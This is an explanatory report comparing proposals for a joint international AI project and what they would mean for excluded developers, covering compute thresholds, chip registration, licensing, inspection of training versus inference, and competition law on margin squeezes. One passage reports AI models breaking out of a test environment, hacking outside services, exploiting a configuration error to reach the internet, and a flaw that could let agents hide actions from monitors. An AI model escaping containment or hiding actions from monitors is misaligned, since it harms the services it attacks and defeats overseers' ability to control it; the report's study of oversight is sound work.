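# What would happen to AI developers left outside a joint international AI project

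## What is a joint international AI project, and whom would it leave outside?

A joint international AI project is a single programme in which several governments run, or at least oversee, the development of the most capable AI systems. Researchers have published several designs for one since 2023. The designs differ over who may join and who decides, and they differ sharply over what happens to companies that train AI models but have no part in the project. A company that the project neither absorbs nor hires is an excluded developer. Depending on the design, it would have to stop its largest training runs, lose its place in the queue for chips, or lose nothing.

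### Training, chips and the price of the frontier

A modern AI model consists mostly of numbers called weights, which determine how it turns an input into an output. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of weights at hundreds of billions to trillions. In training, a computer repeatedly runs the model on examples, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and adjusts the weights slightly. Using the finished model, for example to answer a question or write a program, is called inference. Anyone who has the weights can copy them like any other file and run the model without its developer's help.

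Training and inference both need compute, or calculating capacity, which developers get from specialised chips. To add up a company's or a country's stock of chips, analysts usually convert them into H100-equivalents, based on the H100 chip from the American firm Nvidia. They measure a training run by its total FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. OpenAI's GPT-2 took about 2 × 10^21 FLOP and its GPT-4 about 2 × 10^25, ten thousand times as much, according to Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Frontier training is training a general-purpose model at or near the largest scale yet reached.

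*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) points out that the cost of inference grows with the number of users, while training a given model costs the same whether the developer has a thousand customers or a billion. Its projection starts from about $480 million for a leading training run in 2025, counting hardware and electricity but not salaries. The cost then multiplies by 2.4 each year, reaching roughly $1.15 billion in 2026 and $6.6 billion in 2028. The cluster of chips for such a run would cost some $5.7 billion in 2026. These figures are extrapolated from past trends and may be low, since the chief executive of Anthropic, a leading American developer, had expected runs of $5 billion to $10 billion by 2026.

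The chips are scarce as well as expensive. Nvidia designs them, TSMC in Taiwan makes them, and ASML in the Netherlands supplies machines that chipmakers need. Belfield notes that many steps in this supply chain have only one to three companies, while each item on the international control list for nuclear exports has 6 to 59 manufacturers. In 2024 he wrote that only four or five American technology giants, their AI company partners and their Chinese equivalents could work at the frontier. Abecassis and colleagues reproduce an October 2025 count of chip clusters in which the United States has 1,079,000 H100-equivalents, China has 231,000, and the other G7 countries have 79,000 between them.

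Success at the frontier depends on more than money and chips. Abecassis and colleagues think that Meta struggled despite having plenty of both, partly because it had too few leading researchers. They also cite DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France as companies that came fairly close to the frontier on smaller budgets. Still, frontier development is concentrated enough to make a joint project conceivable. Governments that wanted to take over frontier training, or stop it, would have to deal with perhaps five to ten companies.

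### Four designs and their rules for outsiders

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposed the strictest design, in which one highly secure facility would have a worldwide monopoly on advanced AI. ("AGI", artificial general intelligence, has no settled definition, but it usually means a system that matches or outperforms people at most economically valuable work.) All other advanced development would become illegal. Member states would set a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which the law prohibits a training run or attaches conditions to it. They would order cloud-computing companies, which supply almost all AI developers, to block any run above it. In a variant with two thresholds, companies could train between the two under audits and close monitoring, and runs above the higher one would be prohibited by default.

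Hausenloy and colleagues suggest setting the ban's threshold at 10^24 FLOP of training compute. GPT-4, which was already on sale when they wrote, took about twenty times that much, so the ban would have stopped its developer from training the same model again in the same way. They would lower the threshold as algorithms became more efficient. Makers of narrow systems, such as those for medical imaging or fraud detection, would carry on as before. The proposal doesn't address the ban's political feasibility or the legislation behind it, including what a state would owe a company that had to stop.

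In January 2026, the research organisation Forethought published *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, a note by the philosopher William MacAskill. It proposes a looser design modelled on Intelsat, the intergovernmental body set up to run communications satellites. The founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which all matter to chip production. They would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to build the system.

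The rule for everyone else appears in three conflicting versions. In the note's summary, members ban all frontier training outside the project. A later table limits the ban to frontier models for AI research and development. The draft treaty in the appendix, which Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* gives in full, contains no outright ban. It allows a training run above 10^27 FLOP if the project approves the run and can verify that the developer is not giving the model any meaningful ability to automate AI research. The project could change this threshold later.

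An excluded developer would care a great deal which version prevailed. Under the treaty text, it needs no permission below 10^27 FLOP, a threshold a thousand times higher than MAGIC's. A 10^27 FLOP run would cost about a billion dollars on Belfield's 2024 estimates. Above that threshold, the developer faces a licensing system, and if it could satisfy the inspectors, it might go on training at any scale. Forethought labels the note work in progress and expects many specifics to be wrong, so the discrepancy may be an oversight. But anyone turning the proposal into law would have to choose between a ban and a licensing system.

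The draft would also let later members, including companies and individuals, buy 23 per cent of the project's equity in stages. Company shares would earn part of the profits but carry no votes, and only states would sit on the board. Forethought proposes this to make the plan more acceptable to the private sector and to raise capital. Who qualifies is again unclear. The treaty text invites "major companies" worth more than $1 trillion to become members, while the table in the note opens membership to any company that buys equity and accepts the rules. Either way, a shareholder without a contract is still an excluded developer, because it takes no part in the training.

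Belfield's proposal would produce a similar concentration without forbidding anything. His US-led Allied Public-Private Partnership would be structured like the F-35 fighter programme, in which Lockheed Martin leads and subcontractors from allied countries do part of the work. In a pilot, the governments would commit in advance to buying the next generation of AI chips, build a cluster and train a frontier model on it. If that went well, they would repeat it on a larger scale roughly every one or two years, and chipmakers would sell their newest chips to the project first, perhaps eventually to the project alone. After training its model, the project would pass those chips on to licensed companies and public bodies in member countries and receive the next generation.

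A private developer that stayed out could train models below frontier scale or build on other developers' models. No law would stop it from doing more, but it would lack the chips, and without a licence it might not be able to get second-hand ones either. The arrangement works only as long as access to chips determines who reaches the frontier. Belfield concedes that the case for the partnership would be much weaker if larger training runs stopped producing much better models, if algorithms improved sharply, or if developers learned to spread training over many sites.

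The blueprint by Abecassis and colleagues, which the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published in November 2025, contains no restriction on outside developers, so nobody would have to stop. It is meant for "bridge powers", countries that are strong in AI research and have some computing capacity, but not enough to stay at the frontier alone. These countries would pool chips, researchers and data to train their own model and depend less on American and Chinese suppliers. OpenAI or DeepSeek would continue with one more competitor, which might also hire away some of their staff, since Abecassis and colleagues hope to "call home" researchers who now work abroad.

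The larger change would be for AI companies inside the member countries. With cheap, guaranteed access to the shared model, they could leave the costly early stages of training to the partnership and concentrate on applications and on post-training, the further training of an already trained model. Abecassis and colleagues count this as a benefit, like that of a public railway, which saves firms from laying their own track. A company that had hoped to become a frontier developer itself might not consider it a benefit.

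The proposals also differ in how much an outsider could undermine their goals. MAGIC is meant to keep dangerous systems from being built anywhere, so one capable company outside it would mean the whole scheme had failed. Forethought and Belfield want the project to have a comfortable lead, which a strong outsider would shorten. The bridge powers want independence, which they could have no matter how many rivals were still operating.

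### How a company ends up outside

The leading American developers would most likely be left outside by losing the contract, at least under Forethought's design. The project might hire one company or several. Under the draft treaty, the choice is a major decision that requires two-thirds of the votes, which are allocated by equity. The United States would hold 52 per cent and the other eight founders 15 per cent between them. The United States could therefore block any candidate but could not appoint one alone, while the nine founders together would have just enough votes, with 67 per cent. A company that lost such a vote would have more to lose than any other excluded developer, but it would also have the most resources, because it would still have its researchers, customers and existing models.

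Other companies might not want the job. Belfield says protection against foreign intelligence services would involve checks on employees' finances and private lives, work in windowless secure rooms, a ban on personal phones in the building, and limits on foreign travel. He expects these measures to slow research and make it harder to recruit and keep staff. Companies would also have to share profits and decisions. As an inducement, Forethought's project would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than the contractor could otherwise have had. MAGIC would recruit scientists and make no offer for a company to accept or refuse.

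The proposals differ in which companies they would exclude by nationality. Belfield rules out Chinese participation because he considers the risk of espionage and theft unacceptable. The bridge powers' partnership is for countries other than the United States and China, and it would try to avoid computing centres owned by foreign companies, which would leave the American giants outside. Hausenloy and colleagues would include both the United States and China and open membership to every state. Forethought would invite China, though not as a founder, and would let members reject an applicant by a two-thirds vote. A company whose home state stays out is in a different legal position from one that merely lost a contract, because the project's rules bind it only if that state adopts them.

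Most AI firms are already too small to afford frontier training, so neither a 10^27 FLOP threshold nor a queue for the newest chips would change their plans much. A threshold as low as MAGIC's would extend the ban well beyond the few largest companies, to developers who had never trained at the frontier and had no prospect of a contract. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. Both needed less compute than GPT-4 but exceed MAGIC's threshold.

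### A joint project is not a halt

Some proposals would stop everyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival, drafted an agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would prevent its creation, perhaps for decades. People could still use present-day AI. Scher and colleagues mention a joint project among several alternatives and reject them all. They argue that nobody yet knows how to make such systems share human values, and that changing who runs the work would not solve that problem.

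Under a halt, no company gets ahead of its rivals, and the best model in the world stays about as capable as it was. Under a joint project, others keep developing better models. Companies outside the project may be able to rent or imitate those models, but they may also see a contractor win the work they wanted. They would therefore probably be more tempted to evade the rules than under a halt, though no one has tested this.

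Policing would look much the same in both cases, since inspectors would have to find the chips and establish what their owners were doing with them. Hausenloy and colleagues and Forethought cover policing briefly. The MIRI draft, which sets a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, covers it in detail, so it is useful evidence on how governments might restrain excluded developers, even though it includes no joint project.

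### What governments had done by December 2026

No government appears to have proposed or begun an exclusive joint project by early December 2026, although private planning would not show up in the news. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported in September that the two countries had agreed to talk about AI. Before a meeting in Shenzhen in November, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the talks aimed to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control and set up a direct channel for serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Each country would keep developing its own systems.

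VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes Donald Trump as opposing "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. Forethought's and Belfield's designs both depend on American leadership, so neither looked close to happening. The same article reports that Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, called for a pause in advanced development and a ban on superintelligence, which would be a halt rather than a joint project.

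Europe came closer to a non-exclusive joint project. On 2 December 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland and the European Commission launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), as the Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) announced. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* describes it as joint work on frontier models to reduce reliance on American and Chinese providers. The initiative plans a non-profit laboratory that would start work in the second quarter of 2027 and remain open to other states. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* puts the resources for the first phase at more than €1 billion. Private partners, including the American chipmaker AMD, have pledged €800 million of this over five years, partly as computing time and engineering help.

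The seven states are also considering a contribution of 100 million processor-hours a year, equivalent to about 11,400 chips running continuously. If all were H100s, they would equal roughly one per cent of the American stock that Abecassis and colleagues reported for October 2025. The laboratory's intended subjects, such as models of the physical world and new learning methods, suggest that it will not try to match the largest language models in size. The published plans do not restrict other developers. The founders speak of open science and of spin-off businesses but have not yet settled the licences for results, models or weights, so it is still unclear what outside companies could take from the project.

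## How would frontier training at excluded companies be stopped?

None of the joint-project proposals contains a timetable for winding down training at excluded companies. Most of the steps come from two treaty drafts: the halt agreement by Scher and colleagues, and *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* by Miotti (2023), one of the three people behind MAGIC. Miotti's draft writes MAGIC's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP into treaty articles. Together, the drafts suggest that governments would first find out who is training what, then stop the runs in progress, decide which later runs need a licence, bring the chips under supervision, and settle what companies may do with the models they already have. No government has carried out such a wind-down, so the evidence consists of these drafts, some arithmetic and a few weeks of voluntary pauses at OpenAI.

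### Declaring runs and chips

From 2023 to January 2025, a US executive order required developers to notify the government before training a model above 10^26 FLOP, explain how they would limit its hazards and share the results of tests for dangerous abilities. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, points out that the order did not specify which tests to run. Developers also did not need the government's permission to train.

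The agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues goes much further, requiring the state where a training run above 10^22 FLOP will take place to report it to an international technical body before it starts. The state must also provide all the training code, supervised access to the data and an estimate of the total compute. Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each state must register every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents, listing the chips' location, type, quantity, serial numbers and connections, and it must update the register at least every 90 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement compares such a cluster to one at a well-funded university laboratory, so registration would reach far beyond frontier developers.

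The excluded companies most able to train frontier models would be the easiest to find, because they need the largest computing sites. Scher and colleagues think the size and power consumption of a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents make it hard to hide, and that intelligence services could probably locate one with 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be hard to find. They therefore mention staged registration as an alternative, with the largest sites registering within 10 days and those above 10,000 chips within the following 30.

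### Freezing runs in progress

A large cluster passes a low compute threshold almost at once. An H100 in training performs about 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second, roughly 40 per cent of its rated maximum, which adds up to about 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP over 100 days. A 100-day run therefore needs about 290 chips to reach 10^24 FLOP, 29,000 to reach 10^26, and 290,000 to reach 10^27. The 29,000-chip cluster would pass 10^24 FLOP after one day, and the 290,000-chip cluster in under two and a half hours.

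Miotti's treaty would have states prepare and regularly test emergency plans for stopping a training run before or immediately after it crosses the ceiling. With clusters of this size, an authority that waited for signs of a violation would usually act too late, so it would need to know about the run beforehand.

Stopping a training run is technically simple. Developers regularly save copies of a partly trained model, called checkpoints, so a freeze would delay them and idle their chips but destroy little finished work. It's less clear how the law should treat the checkpoint. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues allows up to 10^24 FLOP for a new model and up to 10^23 for further training of any AI that existed before the agreement. Suppose a company had spent 5 × 10^24 FLOP on an unfinished model when the agreement took effect. It could claim that the checkpoint was an existing AI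 and ask for another 10^23 FLOP to make it usable. But if inspectors counted the whole process as one new run, it would already be at five times the limit. The draft doesn't settle which reading is right, and every frontier developer with a run under way would have a reason to dispute it.

OpenAI's experience in 2026 gives some idea of what a freeze involves. In July its models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reported. (Reinforcement learning is a kind of post-training in which a model attempts tasks and the computer adjusts its weights to make successful behaviour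 more likely.) That pause lasted two weeks, but the largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, and some smaller experiments were still on hold after that, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. Other small-scale training, evaluations and work on customer products continued throughout.

OpenAI paused training a second time in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. This time the company also suspended internal use of its frontier models. It resumed both on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

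OpenAI chose the scope of both pauses and decided when to end them. Before the October restart, it had teams of AI agents attack its defences and repaired the flaws they found. Earlier in the year, two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had reviewed its internal systems in a pilot and found several vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The published accounts name no outsider who confirmed that the training had stopped.

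The pauses show that a leading developer can stop its largest runs for a few weeks and keep its business going. They are weak evidence about a compulsory stop, because OpenAI wanted the work done for its own reasons and expected to resume. Companies can also withdraw voluntary commitments. Anthropic once promised to pause training if its models' capabilities exceeded its ability to control them, but it withdrew the promise in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

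### What a licence would require

An excluded developer would have to wait, possibly for years, while a rival with the contract kept training. A licensing authority would need its own staff on site and the power to refuse a restart. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP can begin only after an American and a Chinese inspector, both physically present, approve it in writing. They check that the code uses only techniques from an approved list, which is meant to prevent new methods from raising capability without extra compute. The draft's technical body can demand checkpoints during the run and order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities.

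Forethought's licence depends on whether the training would let a model automate AI research, which is harder to judge, and Forethought doesn't describe a test for it. Scher and colleagues would also have preferred to limit capabilities, but they settled on compute because no one can confidently predict a new AI's capabilities before it is trained. If they are right, approval at the start of a run could only be provisional. Inspectors would have to test checkpoints as the model improved and stop the run if necessary, perhaps after the company had spent most of the money.

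Forethought's design also creates a conflict of interest, because the project would decide whether an outside company may train a model that could compete with its own. Scher and colleagues' proposal avoids this problem because its technical body has no model to sell. A joint project could avoid it by having a separate agency issue licences, but Forethought's draft treaty doesn't do so.

### Where the thresholds fall

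The table compares the proposed thresholds. Its chip counts assume the 100-day run described above. It lists the models for which the sources give figures, most of which come from 2025 data compiled by the research organisation Epoch AI.

| Training compute | Source and rule | H100s for a 100-day run | Known models above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 FLOP | Miotti: regulation and safeguards | Fewer than 1 | GPT-2 and larger models |
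| 10^22 FLOP | Scher and colleagues: report, approval and monitoring | 3 | DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-120B, GPT-4 |
| 10^23 FLOP | Scher and colleagues: ban on further training of existing models | 29 | Not applicable to a model's first training |
| 10^24 FLOP | Hausenloy and colleagues, Miotti, Scher and colleagues: ban on training | 290 | DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-120B, GPT-4 |
| 10^26 FLOP | US executive order, revoked in 2025: notice to the government | 29,000 | None of these |
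| 10^27 FLOP | Forethought: licence from the project | 290,000 | None of these |

DeepSeek-V3, trained with about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, is the smallest of the four models that a 10^24 ceiling would have barred. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above that ceiling in mid-2025, while MIRI counts about 30 above 10^25. GPT-4 would have needed fifty times more compute to reach Forethought's threshold of 10^27. There are no public compute estimates for the leading closed models of 2026, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, so outsiders can't tell whether any of them passed that threshold. A licensing authority would have to rely on developers' declarations until it could check them against the chip register.

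At the 2025 price of H100s, the 290 chips for a 10^24 FLOP run would cost about $9 million, which many start-ups could raise. The 290,000 chips for a 10^27 run would cost about $9 billion and take up more than a quarter of the American stock in the October 2025 count that Abecassis and colleagues reproduce. The same run would take about 125 days on all the Chinese chips in that count. Governments would therefore have to supervise far more companies under a 10^24 ban than under a 10^27 licence.

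The drafts share the figure of 10^24 FLOP but count operations differently. Miotti defines a FLOP as an operation on 32-bit numbers, but developers now do much of their training with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, which are less precise and faster to process. A company could therefore argue that most of its operations didn't count. Scher and colleagues address this by converting operations to their 16-bit equivalent or counting them as they are, whichever gives the higher total.

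None of the thresholds would be permanent. Miotti proposes reviewing them every year. Scher and colleagues would let the head of the technical body make urgent changes that take effect immediately and last up to thirty days without approval from the United States and China. A company's limit could therefore change partway through its planning for the year.

### A ban or a shortage of chips

Governments could also leave training legal but make the chips unobtainable. In the United States this might not need a new law. The Defense Production Act allows the president to compel companies to accept national defence contracts and to control the distribution of the materials and services involved. Hastings-Woodhouse, writing about a project run by the US government alone, suggests that using these powers could amount to a ban on outside frontier training, because the project would monopolise the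 necessary computing capacity. She adds that the feasibility of such measures is contested, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

Denying chips to a company takes effect slowly. A company that already had 290,000 H100-equivalents could finish a 10^27 run within 100 days of losing its supplier and then begin another. Scher and colleagues estimate that AI chips are useful for only a few years, so denial would become more effective as the existing stock aged. A ban on such runs could apply to the same company from the first day, if inspectors could tell whether it was complying.

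Cutting off an excluded developer's chip supply would hurt it more than a ban on training, because it uses the same kinds of chips to serve its customers. A training ban would leave that business intact, but a company that could get no chips would eventually have to turn customers away. Forethought's draft treaty reserves purchases of frontier chips (the H100 or better) for member countries, so companies in those countries could presumably still buy them. But its accompanying note raises the possibility of selling sufficiently advanced chips only to the project, which would put an excluded developer in California in much the same position as one in a non-member country.

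Denying companies chips limits what they can do if they decide to break the law, so Scher and colleagues combine it with a legal ban. Their draft prohibits training above the ceiling and has inspectors track every new AI chip from the factory to a registered site. If chips can't be tracked, production stops. Supervised sales within the agreement are normally allowed, but sales outside it are refused by default.

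### Telling training from inference

Governments that let companies keep their chips for inference have to make sure nobody uses them for training. Hausenloy and colleagues would leave this to cloud-computing companies. They argue that these companies already track the size of training runs for ordinary business reasons, so no new domestic monitoring would be needed. This would work best for developers that rent their chips. A developer with its own data centres has no cloud provider to stop it, and Google, which is both a cloud provider and a frontier developer, would be policing itself.

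Scher and colleagues would put the chips under international supervision. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a larger site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. In the United States, the government might do this through eminent domain and pay compensation. Any transfer of chips would need 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval. Broken chips would count as working ones until inspectors had certified their destruction, so that a company couldn't report working chips as broken and use them elsewhere.

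At the supervised sites, inspectors would rely on the fact that, with the methods of 2025, chips exchange far more data with one another in training than in inference. Connecting the chips with low-bandwidth cables would therefore let the operator use them to answer customers' questions but not to train a large model. Inspectors could also measure power, heat and network traffic, and install tamper-proof cameras. They could have the operator declare what the chips had been doing, then rerun some of that work to see whether the results matched. If none of this gave enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

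These methods are less reliable for some kinds of training. During reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its time generating attempts at a task, which is inference, and its weights change only in between. Developers might also find ways to train over slow connections, so Scher and colleagues would restrict research on such methods. They hope that chips will eventually contain secure mechanisms that report or limit how the chips are used, but expect these to take another two to five years to develop. Until then, people would have to supervise on site, as at American nuclear power plants, each of which has two resident government inspectors.

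It is even harder to establish what a finished model is being used for. An excluded company could stop training and have its existing models look for better algorithms, using only inference. Scher and colleagues did not think the models of August 2025 were clearly capable enough for this to matter much, but they warned that monitoring would become harder, and perhaps impossible, if capabilities kept advancing before an agreement took effect. OpenAI suspended internal use as well as training in September 2026, which shows that a developer may already see risks in what its unreleased models do between training runs.

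Clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents would remain outside this supervision. At 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second per chip, such a cluster would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues estimate two years because they assume 8-bit training and more efficient use of the chips. Either way, the cluster would be of little use to a company trying to catch up with a joint project. But it could reach the 10^23 FLOP cap on post-training in about six months, or in 73 days on Scher and colleagues' assumptions. The exemption for small clusters therefore weakens the post-training cap much more than the ban on new models.

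### Finished models and their customers

Miotti's treaty contains the harshest rule on finished models. It prohibits deploying, transferring, possessing and using systems above 10^24 FLOP, as well as developing them. Read literally, it would require OpenAI to delete GPT-4 and stop serving it, and the same would apply to every other model above the ceiling. Businesses that had built products on these models would lose access to the models too. The treaty's emergency plans accordingly include withdrawing access to a model's API, the connection through which customers' software uses it.

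Scher and colleagues would let companies keep running their existing models on supervised chips. They point out that the weights of many such models are already public, so nobody could prevent their use, but governments could prevent large modifications. The 10^23 FLOP limit on post-training is meant to do this. Companies could still correct faults or adapt a model to a new task, and a run at the limit would occupy 29 H100s for 100 days. Any run above 10^22 FLOP would need the inspectors' approval. The technical body could also make exceptions for activities such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, even above the normal ceilings.

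The cap applies to each post-training run, and the definitions don't cover when two runs count as one. A company could therefore avoid the cap by splitting a large modification into many runs just below 10^22 FLOP, none of which would need approval. To enforce the cap, an authority would have to add up all the training a model had received since the agreement took effect.

The MAGIC proposal by Hausenloy and colleagues calls for "nonproliferation of AI models everywhere else" but doesn't specify whether this covers models already on sale. Forethought's draft treaty has no rule about finished models, so companies would presumably keep them and continue selling access.

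Permission to make small updates would be more valuable to a company under a halt than beside a joint project. If the project offered something better every year, a company limited to small updates would gradually lose its customers, even though nobody had ordered it to close.

Deleting the weights would avoid some risks of theft and misuse, but governments would find it difficult to verify. Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which listed by name the warships that each power had to scrap. Inspectors can watch a shipyard break up a battleship, but a company that deletes a file in front of them may have another copy. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the technical body can demand a copy of any model trained under its supervision, but not of models that companies finished earlier. The excluded developers would keep those weights and have to protect them from theft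 for as long as they remained valuable.

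## Could excluded companies live by building on the project's model?

An excluded developer with no new models to train could become an application developer, a company that sells products built on someone else's model. It would keep its customers and many of its engineers, and buy access to the model, the most expensive part of its products, from the project. Many software companies already work this way, but they can choose between OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others. A joint project with a monopoly on frontier training would be the only supplier of the best model.

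### Renting the model or holding its weights

Belfield describes two ways for the project to share a model after training it. The simpler way is to keep the weights on the project's computers and give users in member countries access through a central API, which makes theft and misuse less likely. The project could instead send the weights securely to licensed private companies or public agencies in each member country. These licensees would fine-tune the model (train it further for particular uses) and sell access to it within their own countries. Member states may want to hold the weights themselves, and the model would respond faster if it ran closer to its users.

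Belfield compares the licensed route to the trade in low-enriched uranium. A central plant enriches uranium enough to fuel a power station but not enough for a bomb, then ships it to power stations that international inspectors monitor. An international AI agency would monitor the licensees in the same way. They could not copy the model, pass it on, or fine-tune it in ways that gave it dangerous capabilities. Their fine-tuning would also have to stay within any general cap on post-training.

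The comparison with nuclear fuel is imperfect. A reactor uses up its fuel, and inspectors can measure what is left, but copying model weights leaves the original file unchanged. A power station also needs more fuel regularly, while a licensee could run the same weights until a better model made them obsolete. To stop a licensee, the project would therefore have to send inspectors, whereas it could cut off an API customer at once.

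Belfield doesn't explain who would choose the licensees or how many there would be. The F-35 programme, which he uses as a model, sorts member countries into three tiers by how much they pay, and a country's tier affects how much technology it receives and how soon. If the project copied this, a company's access would depend partly on its government's contribution. A former frontier developer would otherwise be a strong candidate for a licence, since it already has data centres, security staff and people who know how to fine-tune a large model.

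Forethought's draft treaty offers less. Countries in good standing could buy API access to whichever models the project chose to make available, and other countries would be cut out of all AI-related trade. The United States could block any major decision, including choosing the contractor, deploying a model, releasing its weights or giving a private company the commercial rights. The draft doesn't set prices or give any customer a right to be served. If the project gave the commercial rights to its contractor, an excluded developer would have to buy access from the competitor that won the contract.

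### How a sole supplier could take the profit

A sole supplier can raise the price of access until its customers barely cover their costs, even without changing the list price. In November 2026, OpenAI corrected a billing error about a week after releasing GPT-6.2 Astra. Malik's *OpenAI Says Billing Error Let Users Get More Usage* reports that subscribers then reached their usage limits 40 per cent faster. Those subscribers could switch to another company's model, but the project's customers would have no comparable alternative.

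The supplier can also refuse to serve a company, or sell it only an older model. It can use a new model in its own products several months before anyone else gets it. And it can compete directly with its customers, controlling both their largest cost and the price they can charge.

Suppose the project charges an application developer $12 for the access it needs to serve one customer for a month. The developer spends another $5 on software, staff and support, so it has to charge $17 to break even. The project then sells a rival product for $16. If the developer matches that price, it loses $1 on every sale, even though it is as efficient as the project's own applications team. Competition lawyers call this a margin squeeze. To break even at $16, the developer would have to cut its own costs to $4, a fifth less than the project spends on the same work, or persuade the project to sell it access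 for $11.

The squeeze costs the project money too. If it sells its own product for $16 and spends $5 on the application, it has $11 left to cover the cost of running the model, compared with $12 if it sells access. Chicago school economists have long argued that a monopolist has little reason to drive out the firms that resell its product, because it can take its profit through the access price.

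That argument is weaker if a regulator caps the access price, since the monopolist then has to make its profit on the finished product. It is also weaker if a customer might become a rival. An excluded frontier developer would still have its own researchers and models, so the project or its contractor might give up some profit on each sale for a while to drive that company out of business.

### The same squeeze under EU and American law

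Deutsche Telekom owned Germany's local telephone lines and for some years charged competitors more to use them than its own customers paid for a connection. The European Commission fined it, and in 2010 the EU's Court of Justice upheld the fine. The court held that too small a gap between the two prices can be an abuse even if neither price would be unlawful alone. The test is whether the dominant company could make a profit if it had to pay its own access price. In the example above it could not, because $12 plus $5 is more than $16. The German regulator had approved the access charges, but Deutsche Telekom was still liable because it could have avoided the squeeze by raising its retail prices.

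In *TeliaSonera*, a Swedish broadband case, the same court held in 2011 that a company can commit this abuse even if it had no legal duty to supply its competitors. Whoever alleges the abuse must still show that the squeeze could push competitors out. The court considered this probable when access costs more than the finished product. When access costs less, as in the example, there must be evidence that the squeeze makes it harder for competitors to trade. A loss on every sale should be good evidence of that.

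European courts are more cautious about intervening when a company refuses outright to supply another. Since the *Bronner* judgment of 1998, a company that wants access has normally had to show that it can't do business without that access. In 2025, in a case about Google's Android Auto, the Court of Justice relaxed this requirement for platforms that their owners had designed for others to use. An API open to outside developers might well count as such a platform.

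American law gives the excluded developer much less protection. In *Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court rejected a claim that the telephone company Verizon had broken antitrust law by filling its competitors' orders badly. Even a monopolist can generally choose whom to deal with. The court left only a narrow exception, mainly for a monopolist that ends a voluntary and profitable arrangement. In *linkLine* (2009), internet providers complained of a margin squeeze by AT&T's subsidiaries. The court held that a supplier with no antitrust duty to sell access has no duty to leave its customers a margin. The providers would have had to show that the retail price was predatory, meaning that it was below the supplier's cost and that the supplier was likely to recover its losses later through higher prices. If the project spent $4 on running the model and $5 on the application, a retail price of $16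 would be far above its $9 cost, and the squeezed developer would have no case.

It's doubtful whether either body of law would apply to the project. Intergovernmental organisations usually have immunity in national courts. In 1994 the Court of Justice also held that EU competition rules did not cover the activities of Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, because it was exercising the powers of a public authority. A project that sold API access would look more like a business than Eurocontrol did, but it would also be acting as a public authority when it decided who could have dangerous capabilities. A private contractor that sold the model would be easier to sue. Application developers that wanted reliable protection would need it written into the project's founding treaty.

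### What suppliers have done to customers owned by rivals

In June 2025, Anthropic cut off nearly all of the direct Claude 3.x capacity it provided to Windsurf, which makes a coding tool. In its *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025), Windsurf objected that it had received less than a week's notice. Windsurf stopped offering those models directly to free users and promoted Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at three-quarters of the usual rate. The American Bazaar reported that Windsurf also lacked direct access to Claude 4 on launch day, when competing tools such as Cursor and Devin had it.

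Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said the company cut Windsurf's access to Claude mainly because of the news that OpenAI was buying Windsurf, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). He thought it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI, and he also mentioned a shortage of computing capacity. Anthropic also had a competing coding tool, Claude Code, which it had launched that February. The OpenAI purchase then fell through, and by 16 July Windsurf's paying users had direct access to one of the Claude 4 models.

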